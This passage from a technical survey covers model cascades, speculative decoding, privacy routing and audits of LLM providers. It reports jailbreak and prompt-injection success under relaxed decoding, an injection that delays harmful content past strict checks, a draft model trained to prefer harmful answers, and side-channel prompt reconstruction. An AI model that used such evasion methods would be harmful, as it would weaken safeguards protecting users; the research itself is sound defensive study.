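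*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible answers instead of one. The small model answers each question 16 times, and an answer's score is one minus its share of the 16. The system uses labelled questions to set a cut-off so that the correct answer's score is at or below it at least 1 − α of the time. If exactly one answer meets the cut-off, the system returns it. Otherwise, it sends the question to the large model. Suppose the small model answers A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each, for scores of 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. With a cut-off of 0.5, only A remains, so the system returns it. With a cut-off of 0.8, both A and B remain, so the question goes to the large model.

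With *K* models, the probability that the system accepts an answer and the answer is wrong is at most *K*α. This bound also assumes exchangeable data. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it doesn't yet cover free text. If the last model's set still has several answers, the system returns the most frequent one without a guarantee.

The bound counts errors as a share of all queries, including those for which no stage accepted an answer. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters. If a stage accepts answers to 10 of 100 queries and two are wrong, its errors are 2% of all queries but 20% of the accepted answers, and the 20% is what matters to a user who receives one of those answers.

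Counting errors this way helps the owner because the errors of each stage add up to the total. Sun, Wang and colleagues give each stage its own error budget and test it on separate labelled data, so the owner can see which stage is failing. They also assume a form of exchangeability. Their main comparison uses a total budget of 45%, so the guarantee would allow the system to accept wrong answers for nearly half of all queries.

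### Guarantees when the data change

Kotte calibrated single models on one dataset and used them on another, in cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the limit. Fixed thresholds broke the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each answer did no better at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested. A stricter monitor didn't certify any of the 16, but it still answered 65% to 97% of items on data where the limit was attainable. The monitor needs the correct answer for every item, including those it declined, and few services could supply these answers.

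*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) instead gives more weight to labelled examples that are more common in the new data. These weights depend on how the data have changed, which an owner who doesn't expect an attack can't know in advance.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested its method on 16 sequences of questions that an adversary had arranged in the worst possible order. The method never exceeded its error limit, but in 9 of the 16 sequences it refused every question. The adversary could not write new questions. The method assumes a deterministic verifier, so its guarantee doesn't extend to cascades in which a language model decides whether an answer is correct.

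## Speculative decoding, where a small model drafts and a large one verifies

The guarantee for speculative decoding, unlike those for cascades, does not depend on labelled examples that resemble later queries. In its exact form, speculative decoding produces each possible text with the same probability as the large target model alone, however bad the small draft model is. Some developers relax the rule for accepting drafted tokens to gain speed, and then the guarantee no longer holds. In tests, relaxed rules made jailbreaks and prompt injections much more successful, while scores in mathematics and programming fell only a little. Even the exact form can reveal what a user asked, because someone watching the encrypted traffic can estimate how many drafted tokens the target accepted at each step.

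### How the exact rule works

A large model often spends more time fetching its parameters from memory than doing arithmetic, so checking six tokens at once can take about as long as producing one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) uses this spare capacity. The draft model writes a few tokens, say five. The target model then computes its own probabilities for all five positions, and for the one after them, in a single pass.

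The system goes through the drafted tokens from left to right. If the draft model gave a token probability *q* and the target gives it *p*, the system accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

At the first rejection, the system discards that token and everything after it. It then samples a replacement from the tokens to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the target did, in proportion to *p* − *q*. If the system accepts all five draft tokens, the target adds a sixth. Each pass of the target therefore produces at least one token, which is as many as ordinary generation produces.

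Suppose there are two possible tokens. The draft model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the target model gives them 0.5 and 0.5. When the draft model proposes the first token, the system accepts it with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so that token appears with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The draft model proposes the second token 20% of the time, and the system always accepts it. In the remaining 30% of cases, the system rejects the first token and replaces it with the second, so the second token's total probability is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the output distribution matches the target model's exactly.

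The same argument works for any number of tokens. Accepted drafts give each token a probability of min(*p*, *q*). Both models' probabilities add up to one, so the total chance of a rejection equals the total amount by which the draft model underrated tokens. The replacements therefore add exactly the missing *p* − *q* to each underrated token:

$$\min(p, q) + \max(0,\, p - q) = p$$

Nothing in this proof depends on the quality of the draft model, which affects only the speed. If the system accepts each drafted token with probability α and the draft model writes *k* tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass of the target is

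$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

In the example, α is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and drafting five tokens gives about 2.9 tokens per pass. Leviathan and colleagues made the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL two to three times faster. Replacing the draft model with a simple table of which word tends to follow which still made translation 1.25 times faster.

Exact decoding protects the generated text, but the operator still pays for the computation the target wastes on rejected tokens. With an acceptance rate of 80% and five drafted tokens, generation is about 3.7 times as fast as with the target alone but takes 1.6 times as much arithmetic. If someone found prompts on which the target rejected every drafted token, each pass would produce one token for six tokens' worth of arithmetic.

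### Whether real software keeps to the rule

A software error could break a guarantee that holds in theory. Such errors are easiest to look for at temperature zero. Temperature, the number that divides the logits, controls how random the choice of token is. At zero, the model always picks its top token. Exact decoding then accepts a drafted token only if it is the target's first choice, so the system should produce the same text as the target alone.

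In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The main experiment used three pairs from the Llama and Qwen families, with target models of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters and draft models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion. The 953 prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions designed to reveal social bias or false beliefs, along with ordinary knowledge questions as a control. The main experiment produced 16,783 samples, and further experiments added 48,072.

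Kadadekar detected no change in safety. A test can miss a difference because it has too few samples, so the study used an equivalence test, which passes only if the data rule out a difference of 3 percentage points or more in either direction. Of 27 comparisons, 25 passed. In the other two, both systems had perfect scores, and the statistical formula does not work when that happens.

Comparing the texts directly gives better evidence than these statistics. Under the exact rule, 90.66% of 2,859 outputs matched the target's byte for byte. Kadadekar attributes the mismatches to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so doing the same sum in a different order can change the last digits and therefore which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Only 10 of the 267 outputs that differed received a different safety label.

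In the hardest test, Kadadekar reversed the labels in a human preference dataset and trained a 1B draft model to prefer the harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, while the original draft model refused 93%. When it drafted for an unchanged 3B target, all 4,006 outputs matched those produced with the original.

The statistical evidence has weaknesses. A single comparison could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 7.4 to 8.3 points. Kadadekar reports that one comparison, between two number formats, passed the 3-point test with a difference of 2.7 points, but ruling out a 3-point difference there would take nearly 8,000 prompts even in the most favourable case, and the whole run for that pair had 4,006 samples. Kadadekar also chose the cut-off for a separate effect-size criterion after seeing the data, although the largest difference in refusal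 rates was only a quarter of that cut-off.

The result applies to one version of vLLM, two model families and single questions at temperature zero. A larger test paired a 70B target with an 8B draft model, and the system refused 83.9% of harmful requests. But Kadadekar didn't run the 70B model alone, so this figure can't be compared with that model's own refusal rate. Typical acceptance, a looser rule, also produced no change, because in this software it is almost the same as the exact rule at temperature zero.

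### What happens when the rule is relaxed

The exact rule rejects many harmless tokens, such as "big" where the target model gives "large" a slightly higher probability. A relaxed rule accepts more of them. The simplest version adds a constant to the acceptance probability. With a constant of 0.2, the system in the earlier example accepts the first token with probability 0.825 instead of 0.625. The first token then appears with probability 0.8 × 0.825 = 0.66, and the second with probability 0.34. The acceptance rate rises from 70% to 86%, and each pass produces about 4.3 tokens instead of 2.9.

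Total variation distance measures how far the output has moved from the target. If the relaxed system gives token *x* a probability of *r*(*x*), the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV}(r, p) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |r(x) - p(x)| = \frac{0.16 + 0.16}{2} = 0.16$$

This distance is also the largest difference between the two systems in the probability of any event. It is 0 when the systems are identical and 1 when they have no possible output in common. The draft model's distance from the target is 0.3, so the relaxed rule has moved the output about halfway to the draft model.

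A distance of 0.16 hardly matters if the choice is between "big" and "large", but it can be serious for other tokens. Suppose that, in response to a harmful request, the target would always begin with "Sorry", while the draft model begins with "Sure" 80% of the time. The exact rule never accepts "Sure". With the added constant, the system accepts it in a fifth of the cases where the draft model proposes it, so 16% of answers begin with a word that the target would never have produced.

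Scaling the target's probability instead of adding a constant to it avoids this particular problem. Leviathan and colleagues' own relaxed rule divides *p* by a number ℓ between 0 and 1 before comparing it with *q*. A token can then be at most 1/ℓ times as likely as under the target, and a token the target gives zero probability stays at zero. With ℓ = 0.8, the probabilities in the first example become 0.625 and 0.375.

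*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that most relaxed rules work in one of two ways. Truncation-based rules accept any drafted token that is plausible enough under the target model. Among those tokens, the output follows the draft model's probabilities, not the target's. In the first example, both tokens are plausible, so their output probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2, the same as from the draft model alone. Collaborative rules blend the two models' probabilities, similar to steering, where a system fuses the two models' scores.

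The paper also tested which part of a collaborative rule protects quality. With Qwen2.5-72B as the target and a 0.5B draft model, uncapped blends solved 50% to 66% of a set of programming problems. A version that capped the tokens the draft model overrated most solved 75% to 76%, about as many as exact decoding. The capped version was somewhat slower, with about 5.5 accepted tokens per step instead of 6 to 9. The experiment didn't include attacks, but such a cap also limits how much a draft model can raise the probability of a dangerous token.

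Another collaborative rule uses a trained judge to decide which mismatched tokens to accept, and its quality depended heavily on the judge's training data. Averaged over four settings, the system solved 83% of the problems on a mathematics test with a judge trained mostly on mathematics, and 64% with one trained mostly on code. The judge trained mostly on code also did worse on the programming test, so matching the training data to the task didn't help there.

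### Security falls before usefulness does

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured how relaxed rules affect security. Their attackers send ordinary jailbreaks and prompt injections and don't need to know that the system uses a draft model. The study covers six methods:

- LossySD adds a constant to the acceptance probability.
- BiLD lets the draft model continue while it is confident, and goes back when the target considers a token too unlikely.
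- SpecCascade decides at each token whether to trust the draft model or defer to the target.
- FSD accepts a token if the two models' probabilities are similar enough overall.
- FLy adjusts its strictness to how uncertain the target is.
- MARS also accepts the target's second choice if its logit is close to that of the first.

In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues paired Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B, at temperature zero. They used 200 jailbreak prompts, 200 prompt injections, 164 programming problems and 200 school mathematics problems. They ran each method at many settings, from cautious to aggressive, and averaged the results. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded.

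To compare tests with different scales, they calculate a performance retention rate:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{x - x_{\text{draft}}}{x_{\text{target}} - x_{\text{draft}}}$$

Here *x* is the score of the combined system, and the other two are the scores of the models working alone. A rate of 1 means the combined system scored the same as the target model, and a rate of 0 means it scored the same as the draft model. For the Qwen pair, the average rate was 0.744 on the security tests and 0.905 on the usefulness tests. For the Llama pair, the averages were 0.719 and 0.866.

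The table converts these retention rates back into ordinary scores. The first two score columns come from the paper, and the last two are calculated from the rates.

| Pair and test | Draft alone | Target alone | Exact decoding | Relaxed methods, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: jailbreaks resisted | 19.5% | 89.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Qwen: injections resisted | 3.0% | 82.0% | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen: programs solved | 39.6% | 85.4% | 83% | 80% |
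| Qwen: mathematics solved | 50.0% | 93.0% | 93% | 90% |
| Llama: jailbreaks resisted | 10.5% | 91.5% | 84% | 66% |
| Llama: injections resisted | 6.0% | 83.0% | 82% | 64% |
| Llama: programs solved | 42.7% | 70.1% | 68% | 65% |
| Llama: mathematics solved | 41.0% | 82.0% | 81% | 79% |

Relaxed methods scored 3 to 6 points lower than the target model alone on programming and mathematics, and 15 to 26 points lower on resistance to attacks. For the Llama pair, the share of successful jailbreaks rose from 8.5% to about 34%. The small draft models resist very few attacks, so even a moderate shift towards their behaviour greatly reduces resistance.

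In several methods, security began to fall when the system accepted about 30% of drafted tokens, while usefulness held up until about 70%. An operator who relaxed the acceptance rule until the mathematics score dropped would already have lost much of the protection against attacks.

Relaxing the acceptance rules added speed mainly on jailbreaks, where it was least desirable. There, exact decoding made the Qwen pair only 1.05 times as fast as the target alone, because the two models' answers differed so often. Relaxed rules raised this to 1.54 times by accepting tokens that the target would have rejected. On mathematics, the pair was about 1.8 times as fast as the target alone with or without the relaxed rules. These averages include cautious settings, so an aggressive setting would gain more.

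No method was safe with both the Qwen and Llama model pairs. FSD preserved 92.7% of the target model's resistance to jailbreaks with Qwen but only 61.0% with Llama. MARS preserved 99.3% with Qwen, but it was only 1.13 times as fast as the target alone on jailbreak prompts.

Exact decoding should have a retention rate of 1 on every test, but it scored below 1 on six of the eight. The lowest rate was 0.909, for the Llama pair on jailbreaks, a shortfall of about 15 prompts in 200. Differences of this size can evidently arise without any relaxation, so a small gap between two relaxed methods is weak evidence of a real difference. Kadadekar found that rounding changed the safety label of only 0.35% of outputs, so rounding on that scale probably wouldn't explain a gap of 7 points. The judge, the software or running 32 prompts together could also have contributed.

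The main result still holds when exact decoding is the baseline. Against that baseline, relaxed rules reduced the average retention rate by about 0.23 on security for both model pairs, compared with 0.07 on usefulness for Qwen and 0.09 for Llama. This doesn't conflict with Kadadekar's finding, although both studies worked mainly at temperature zero, because Kadadekar tested rules that accept almost nothing but the target model's top-ranked token, while Zhang and colleagues tested rules that deliberately accept other tokens.

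Some of the difference between security and usefulness may come from easy tests. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* compared SpecCascade with its target model under the same sampling settings. The relaxed rule lowered the score by only 0.38 points on GSM8K, the source of Zhang and colleagues' mathematics problems, but by 6.67 points on AIME, a much harder competition. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 6.67 points equals two problems. Relaxed rules may harm difficult work more than the table suggests.

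### Why the first tokens matter most

An answer that starts with "Sorry" usually refuses, and one that starts with "Sure" usually helps. In mathematics, by contrast, a correct solution can start in many ways, and a mistake can occur at any step.

Zhang and colleagues express this as a limit on how far the average score can move. For each position *t*, they multiply the total variation distance by the sensitivity *I*, which is the most that the choice of token at that position can change the expected score:

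$$|\text{change in score}| \le \sum_t \text{TV}_t \cdot I_t$$

In the earlier example, the distance at the first token was 0.16. If answers starting with "Sorry" end in a refusal 98% of the time and answers starting with "Sure" do 10% of the time, the sensitivity is 0.88. That one token lowers the refusal rate by 0.16 × 0.88, or 14 percentage points. If the first word changed the chance of solving a mathematics problem by only one point, the same distance would lower the success rate by at most 0.16 points.

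To estimate the sensitivity, the researchers tried the target's most probable tokens at a position, let the target finish each answer several times, and compared the average scores. The sensitivity was concentrated in the first few tokens on the security tests and spread more evenly on programming and mathematics. The total variation distance was largest at the beginning on both kinds of test, probably because the two models agree more once they share the start of an answer.

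### Stricter checks at the start

Zhang and colleagues propose SecureSD, a defence that applies the exact rule to the first *L* tokens of an answer and the relaxed rule to the rest. They also tried changing rules gradually, but the abrupt switch gave similar security at a higher speed. They report that SecureSD cut attack success by up to 92.4%, kept 99.8% of the speedup and kept usefulness within 98.4% of existing methods.

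The 92.4% is a best case. The default setting checks only the first token strictly, which worked well for Qwen but not for Llama. The retention rates imply that it reduced successful jailbreaks on the Llama pair only from about 34% to 31%. Checking four tokens strictly reduced them to about 8%, roughly the target's own rate, with almost no loss of speed. The researchers found that Llama's relaxed output stayed far from the target's for more tokens than Qwen's did. They recommend choosing *L* from a small test on the actual pair, or a larger value if testing isn't possible.

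SecureSD raised SpecCascade's retention rate on jailbreaks by 0.598 with the Qwen pair, one of the largest gains, but this figure looks too high. Added to the earlier average of 0.566, it implies the system resisted 101% of the attacks. The two averages may cover different settings.

Results were mixed with larger targets. With Qwen3-32B as the target, retention on jailbreaks rose from 0.727 to 0.973, but the speedup fell from 1.99 to 1.75. With a 70B Llama target, retention on prompt injections rose from 0.512 to 0.956, but retention on jailbreaks rose only from 0.571 to 0.690.

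An attacker who knows about SecureSD could try to delay the harmful part of an answer until the strict checks have ended. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 prompt injections that first made the model repeat the original question, and they applied the exact rule to the first 12 tokens. The Qwen target alone resisted 62.5% of these attacks, compared with 41.5% for the relaxed methods and 60.5% for SecureSD. According to the researchers, when the beginning is close to what the target would write, the draft model's later suggestions fit less well, so the system rejects more of them. They tested only one fixed trick, and an attacker who tried many variations might find a better one.

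### How accepted drafts can reveal a question

The exact rule guarantees the probabilities of the words the system writes, but it doesn't hide how quickly they arrive. Many chatbots stream their answers, sending tokens as soon as they are ready. When the target accepts several drafted tokens, the server sends them together in a larger packet. If the target rejects the first drafted token, the packet contains only one token. These differences in packet size remain visible even when the text is encrypted.

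An internet provider or someone who controls a router can therefore see roughly where the draft model guessed well. This pattern depends on the answer, which depends on the question. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) recorded the patterns for 50 medical questions and trained a classifier to match new patterns to them. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

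| Method | Source of the drafts | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Stored texts | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A separate small model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | The target's own earlier sequences | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The target's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

Only BiLD pairs a small language model, TinyLlama 1.1B, with a larger one, Llama 2 7B. A higher temperature makes the answers to the same question vary more, so the patterns are harder to recognise. Wei and colleagues tested EAGLE on a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user, so the attack isn't limited to a laboratory computer. In the same setting, an earlier attack based on the time between packets was right at most 14.4% of the time, because network delays disturb timing more than they disturb packet sizes.

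The accuracy figures are for an observer who has a complete list of the possible questions. When users rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to at most 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. In another test, the observer trained the classifier on questions about 50 common diseases without knowing what users would ask. For BiLD, the classifier named a disease with similar symptoms 23% to 25% of the time, compared with 6% for random guesses from the same list. On a general chatbot, most questions would be unrelated to the list, so the classifier would produce many false matches.

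The pattern can also expose the operator's data. REST takes its drafts from a collection of stored texts, so any group of tokens that arrives together must appear in that collection. A user could collect about 200,000 different sequences in three hours by repeatedly asking the model to extend phrases that had already leaked. Wei and colleagues recommend drafting only from public data and removing personal details.

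Operators can hide the pattern from anyone watching the network by making every packet the same size. Padding the contents to 1,024 bytes made the attack no better than random guessing, but it also made the contents 230 times as large. Because the original contents are only about 4 or 5 bytes per packet, an answer sent in 500 packets would grow from about 2 kilobytes to about 500 kilobytes. A home connection can easily handle that, but the total could matter to a service with millions of users.

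Adding a random number of bytes, up to 48, enlarged the contents by a factor of only five to eight. It brought the attack's accuracy against BiLD and LADE close to random guessing, but the attack on REST still succeeded about 30% of the time. Sending the tokens from 20 steps together reduced the accuracy for BiLD from 49.2% to 11.2% at a temperature of 0.8 without enlarging the contents, but the user then sees the answer arrive in bursts with longer waits between them. These measures hide the question only from people watching the network, since the provider running the target model can still read the prompt.

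## A device's small model working with a remote large model

A provider can read any prompt that reaches its large model in plain text, so a user's device has to decide what to send. *PRISM*, by Zhan, Shen and colleagues, has the device replace names and other details with random substitutes, and a small local model then completes the large model's answer. Each substitute reveals a provably limited amount, but the rest of the prompt stays readable, and the answers are worse than the large model's own. The device also has to decide whether to trust the reply, because a provider may run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Outsiders can check for this fairly well when the model's weights (its parameters) are public, but with closed models they mostly depend on the provider's cooperation.

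### How PRISM chooses where to run a prompt

PRISM sends a mathematics question unchanged to a cloud model such as GPT-4o. A question about the user's bipolar disorder stays on the device, where a model with 1 to 4 billion parameters answers it alone. The two models work together on cases in between, such as planning a solo holiday.

The device sorts prompts by looking for named entities, such as people, places, dates and sums of money. Each category has a preset weight between 0 and 1, and a prompt's risk score is the sum of the weights of the entities found in it. In one example, a user plans a trip to New York (0.6) in August (0.6) with a friend called Alice (0.8), for 6 days (0.7) and 3,481 euros (0.7), so the score is 3.4.

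The device also looks for a first-person pronoun or a person's name and, if it finds either, marks every entity for protection. It would mark Tokyo in "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo" but not in "Which country is Tokyo located in?" A small trained function turns the score and the marks into a probability for each of the three routes, and the device takes the most probable one.

The rule can miss private questions that the user phrases impersonally. "Which clinics in Boulder treat HIV?" contains no pronoun or name, so PRISM wouldn't mark anything in it.

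### Sending false values on purpose

For the middle group of prompts, PRISM uses local differential privacy. The device adds randomness before anything leaves it, so the user doesn't have to trust the recipient. A random procedure *M* satisfies the definition with a privacy budget of ε if, for any two true values *x* and *x*′ and any output *y*,

$$\Pr[M(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') = y]$$

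A smaller ε means more privacy. The simplest such procedure is randomized response, which sends the true value with probability *p* and otherwise picks one of the other values at random. With *K* possible values,

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1}$$

Suppose there are 10 possible cities and ε = 2. The device sends the true city 7.39 / 16.39, or 45%, of the time, and each of the other nine about 6% of the time. The provider can't be sure that the city it sees is the true one, but if it thought there was a 50% chance that the user was going to Tokyo, seeing "Tokyo" would raise that to 88%.

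PRISM applies randomized response twice, first to an entity's category and then to its value. The New York prompt becomes a request to visit "Bibury Town in 2006 with my friend Monday". A longer version of the paper, *PRISM* (2025), uses a budget of 0.3 for the category and 0.7 for the value in its main experiments. With three choices at each step, as in the New York example, the true category is kept 40% of the time, and when it is, the true value is kept 50% of the time. The real name would therefore reach the cloud model in about 20% of prompts, compared with 11% if the device chose at random.

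Zhan and colleagues' explanation of how they divide the privacy budget ε contradicts their formula. They say that when a word belongs to a sensitive category, such as names, its category gets more protection. But the formula gives the category a larger share of ε in those cases, and therefore less noise. For the most sensitive categories, the formula would leave the category fairly accurate and choose the value completely at random. That may be the better policy, since "Alice" is more private than the fact that the word is a name.

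The cloud model reads the altered prompt and writes an outline of at most 100 tokens, such as "Day 1: Arrival and exploration; Day 2: Cultural visit and local experience". The local model then writes the full answer from the outline and the original prompt. In an example about Tokyo, it adds Shibuya and the Meiji Shrine. These facts have to come from the local model, because the cloud model may not know which city the user meant. The user therefore gets the cloud model's help with structure but little of its knowledge about the details that PRISM hides.

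### What PRISM costs and what it leaves exposed

Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 prompts, 40 each about tourism, medicine, banking and general knowledge. The small models ran on a laptop, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. The energy figures count only the laptop's energy use.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Energy (joules) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model alone | 5.13 | 296 | 8.14 |
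| PRISM | 7.92 | 687 | 6.88 |
| Noise on entities only | 21.22 | 1,771 | 5.94 |
| Noise on every token | 20.56 | 1,708 | 5.72 |
| Local model alone | 17.84 | 1,574 | 5.09 |

PRISM closes about 59% of the quality gap between the local model and the cloud model. Some of that gain comes from prompts it sends to the cloud without protection, but the paper doesn't report results separately for the three routes. The 40 general-knowledge prompts contained nothing sensitive. If they all went straight to the cloud and scored 8.14, the other 120 averaged only about 6.5. The comparison also makes PRISM look faster than it is on private prompts, because the two noise methods put every prompt through the slower process.

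The paper reports that all eight model pairs tested scored at least 6.9, but its table gives 5.28 for GPT-4o with TinyLlama. With Qwen3-235B as the cloud model, TinyLlama scored 7.19.

Zhan and colleagues do not report testing PRISM against attacks, so nobody has shown how much a determined provider could recover. They support its privacy with a theorem that covers only the entities the software recognises. If the software had a 95% chance of recognising each entity independently, it would recognise every entity in a five-entity prompt only about 77% of the time.

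The limit also applies to only one entity at a time. The longer version of the paper shows that the budgets add up when several entities change together. With ε = 1 for each of five related details, the factor in the definition rises from 2.7 to 148. Repetition weakens the protection in the same way. In the example with 10 cities, if the device drew a new substitute for each of 20 prompts, the true city would appear about nine times and each other city about once. A device could avoid this by reusing one substitute.

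The words around named entities can also identify a person. In one of the paper's medical examples, PRISM replaces the patient's name with "IBM" but sends her age, sex and symptoms to the cloud unchanged. Zhan and colleagues warn that deleting the name Bob from a record does little good if that record and another mention the same black dog, but PRISM wouldn't hide "black dog" because it isn't a named entity. Tippe (2026) calls entity recognition "fundamentally insufficient" against such contextual clues and proposes a filter that reasons about what a motivated intruder could work out.

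### Moving the small model into protected hardware

*CoTrust* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the small model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operator's software. It uses Intel's TDX, which is available on server processors and protects a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator can't read. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it has loaded, which users can check before they send any data, a process called remote attestation.

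The large model runs outside the TEE. It receives several versions of the user's text with identifying details removed, and produces a "consensus scaffold", which contains the reasoning for an answer without the private information. Inside the TEE, the small model combines the scaffold with the full text and writes the answer. Ma and colleagues report that, on question answering and summarization, CoTrust performed nearly as well as a large model with full access to the text and better than earlier privacy methods.

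The hardware protects the full text but not the versions that leave it, so CoTrust, like PRISM, depends on how well the software removes identifying details. Sending several versions may also add a risk, since a provider could combine them to recover details if each version hid different ones.

A malicious operator can also learn a lot about what happens inside the TEE through side channels, which are indirect signals such as which parts of memory a program uses and when. Intel excludes side-channel attacks from those that TDX is meant to stop. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used these signals to reconstruct prompts while a language model ran under TDX. The operator's software is allowed to block access to parts of the virtual machine's memory. When the program tries to use a blocked part, the processor notifies the operator's software, which records the location, unblocks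 it and lets the program continue. Measuring how long memory reads take then gives a more precise location.

The attack works during tokenization, when software looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, because the locations it reads depend on the words. Prompts reconstructed from a single recording were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. Hornetz and colleagues didn't test CoTrust, but its small model also has to tokenize the user's full text under TDX. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory use doesn't depend on the text, and they consider the slowdown acceptable. Removing the side channels would require hardware changes. Encrypted memory also doesn't hide network traffic patterns, such as those that speculative decoding produces.

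Other designs split a single model, keeping part of it in the TEE and sending the heavy computation to ordinary hardware. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes weaknesses in this approach. CoTrust instead uses two separate models.

A provider can also put the whole large model in a TEE, so no one has to remove anything from the prompt. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes such a system, built with AMD and Nvidia processors. Its users still have to trust both chip makers and their firmware. The demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so they also had to trust closed-source software there. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* found that straightforward use of this hardware made the model 1.87 times slower, because the processors encrypt data passing between them.

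### When the provider runs a cheaper model

A provider saves money if it answers with a smaller model or a compressed copy of the promised one. The usual form of compression is quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect such substitution.

The easiest tests use only the text of the answers. A classifier trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. But Cai and colleagues found that classifiers trying to tell each of four models from its 8-bit copy were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because models rarely give their number of parameters correctly and the provider can instruct them to give another name.

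A statistical test can compare many answers from the provider with many from a trusted copy of the model. It counts how often the two sets have the same token in the same position, then checks whether they differ more than two random halves of the combined answers would. When a provider used a compressed copy for only 20% of answers, the test detected it about 5% of the time, which was also its false positive rate. Honest providers can also fail the test, because different software produces slightly different answers from the same model.

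Benchmark scores were also too similar to reveal whether a provider had substituted a compressed model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. On a set of hard science questions, the copy scored higher. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and use the genuine model only for those. Cai and colleagues argue that substitution matters because compression can change a model's safety or biases without affecting its scores, and because undisclosed changes make research hard to reproduce.

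Newer tests try to detect partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the promised model locally and calculates how likely that model would have been to write each answer the provider returns. The test has to allow for a range of honest settings, since comparing the provider with only one setup could make a legitimate choice look like fraud. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also needs a local copy of the model, and it doesn't test its method against a provider who knows the method.

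*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) audits relays, which are services that pass requests on to other companies' models. It compares a relay's answers with a fingerprint taken from a reference service, and covers 16 models, including some from the Claude and GPT families. Such a test can catch a dishonest reseller without access to the weights, but not a developer whose own service supplied the reference.

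### Comparing probabilities and recomputing answers

Some providers return the probability of each token, or its logarithm, along with the text. An auditor who has the weights can compute these probabilities and compare them with the provider's. Even small changes to the weights affect them, so Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software tests they examined. It isn't fully reliable, because the probabilities also vary with the hardware and software. A provider can also stop returning them. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the 20 most probable tokens at each step, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none.

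An auditor can also recompute the answer, but comparing the two finished texts doesn't work. Across 100 prompts, Cai and colleagues never got exactly the same text from a provider and their own copy of the model, even with both set to always pick the most probable token. One rounding difference can change a word, and everything after it then differs.

*DiFR* (2025) checks each token given the provider's own earlier tokens, so one difference doesn't affect the rest. The provider and the auditor share the seed, the number that determines the random choices, so the auditor can predict nearly every token and measure how far the provider's choices depart from the prediction. The method distinguished 4-bit copies of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Auditors can already use it on open models without a shared seed by asking for the most probable token each time.

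As in speculative decoding, checking finished text takes less time than writing it, and *VeriLLM* (2025) uses this to check a whole answer in one pass. An auditor needs to check only a sample of requests. If a provider cheats on 5% of requests and the test is perfect, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, as long as the provider can't tell which requests the auditor will check. VeriLLM therefore makes its checks look the same as ordinary requests.

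Some methods compare the model's internal activations instead of its tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out that a provider could pass this check by writing the text with any method, running the promised model over it afterwards and submitting the resulting activations. These would show only that the promised model can process the text, not that it wrote it.

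A phone can't recompute a 70-billion-parameter model's answers, so someone else has to check them. Checking answers to the user's real prompts lets the checker read those prompts. If the checker uses its own test prompts instead, the provider may be able to recognise them.

### Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider carried out a computation correctly without revealing the model's weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights, and then proves that an answer came from those weights. The main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* puts at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Most systems also prove the computation of a simplified model that uses whole numbers. If an honest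 provider's real model gives slightly different results, the provider cannot prove them.

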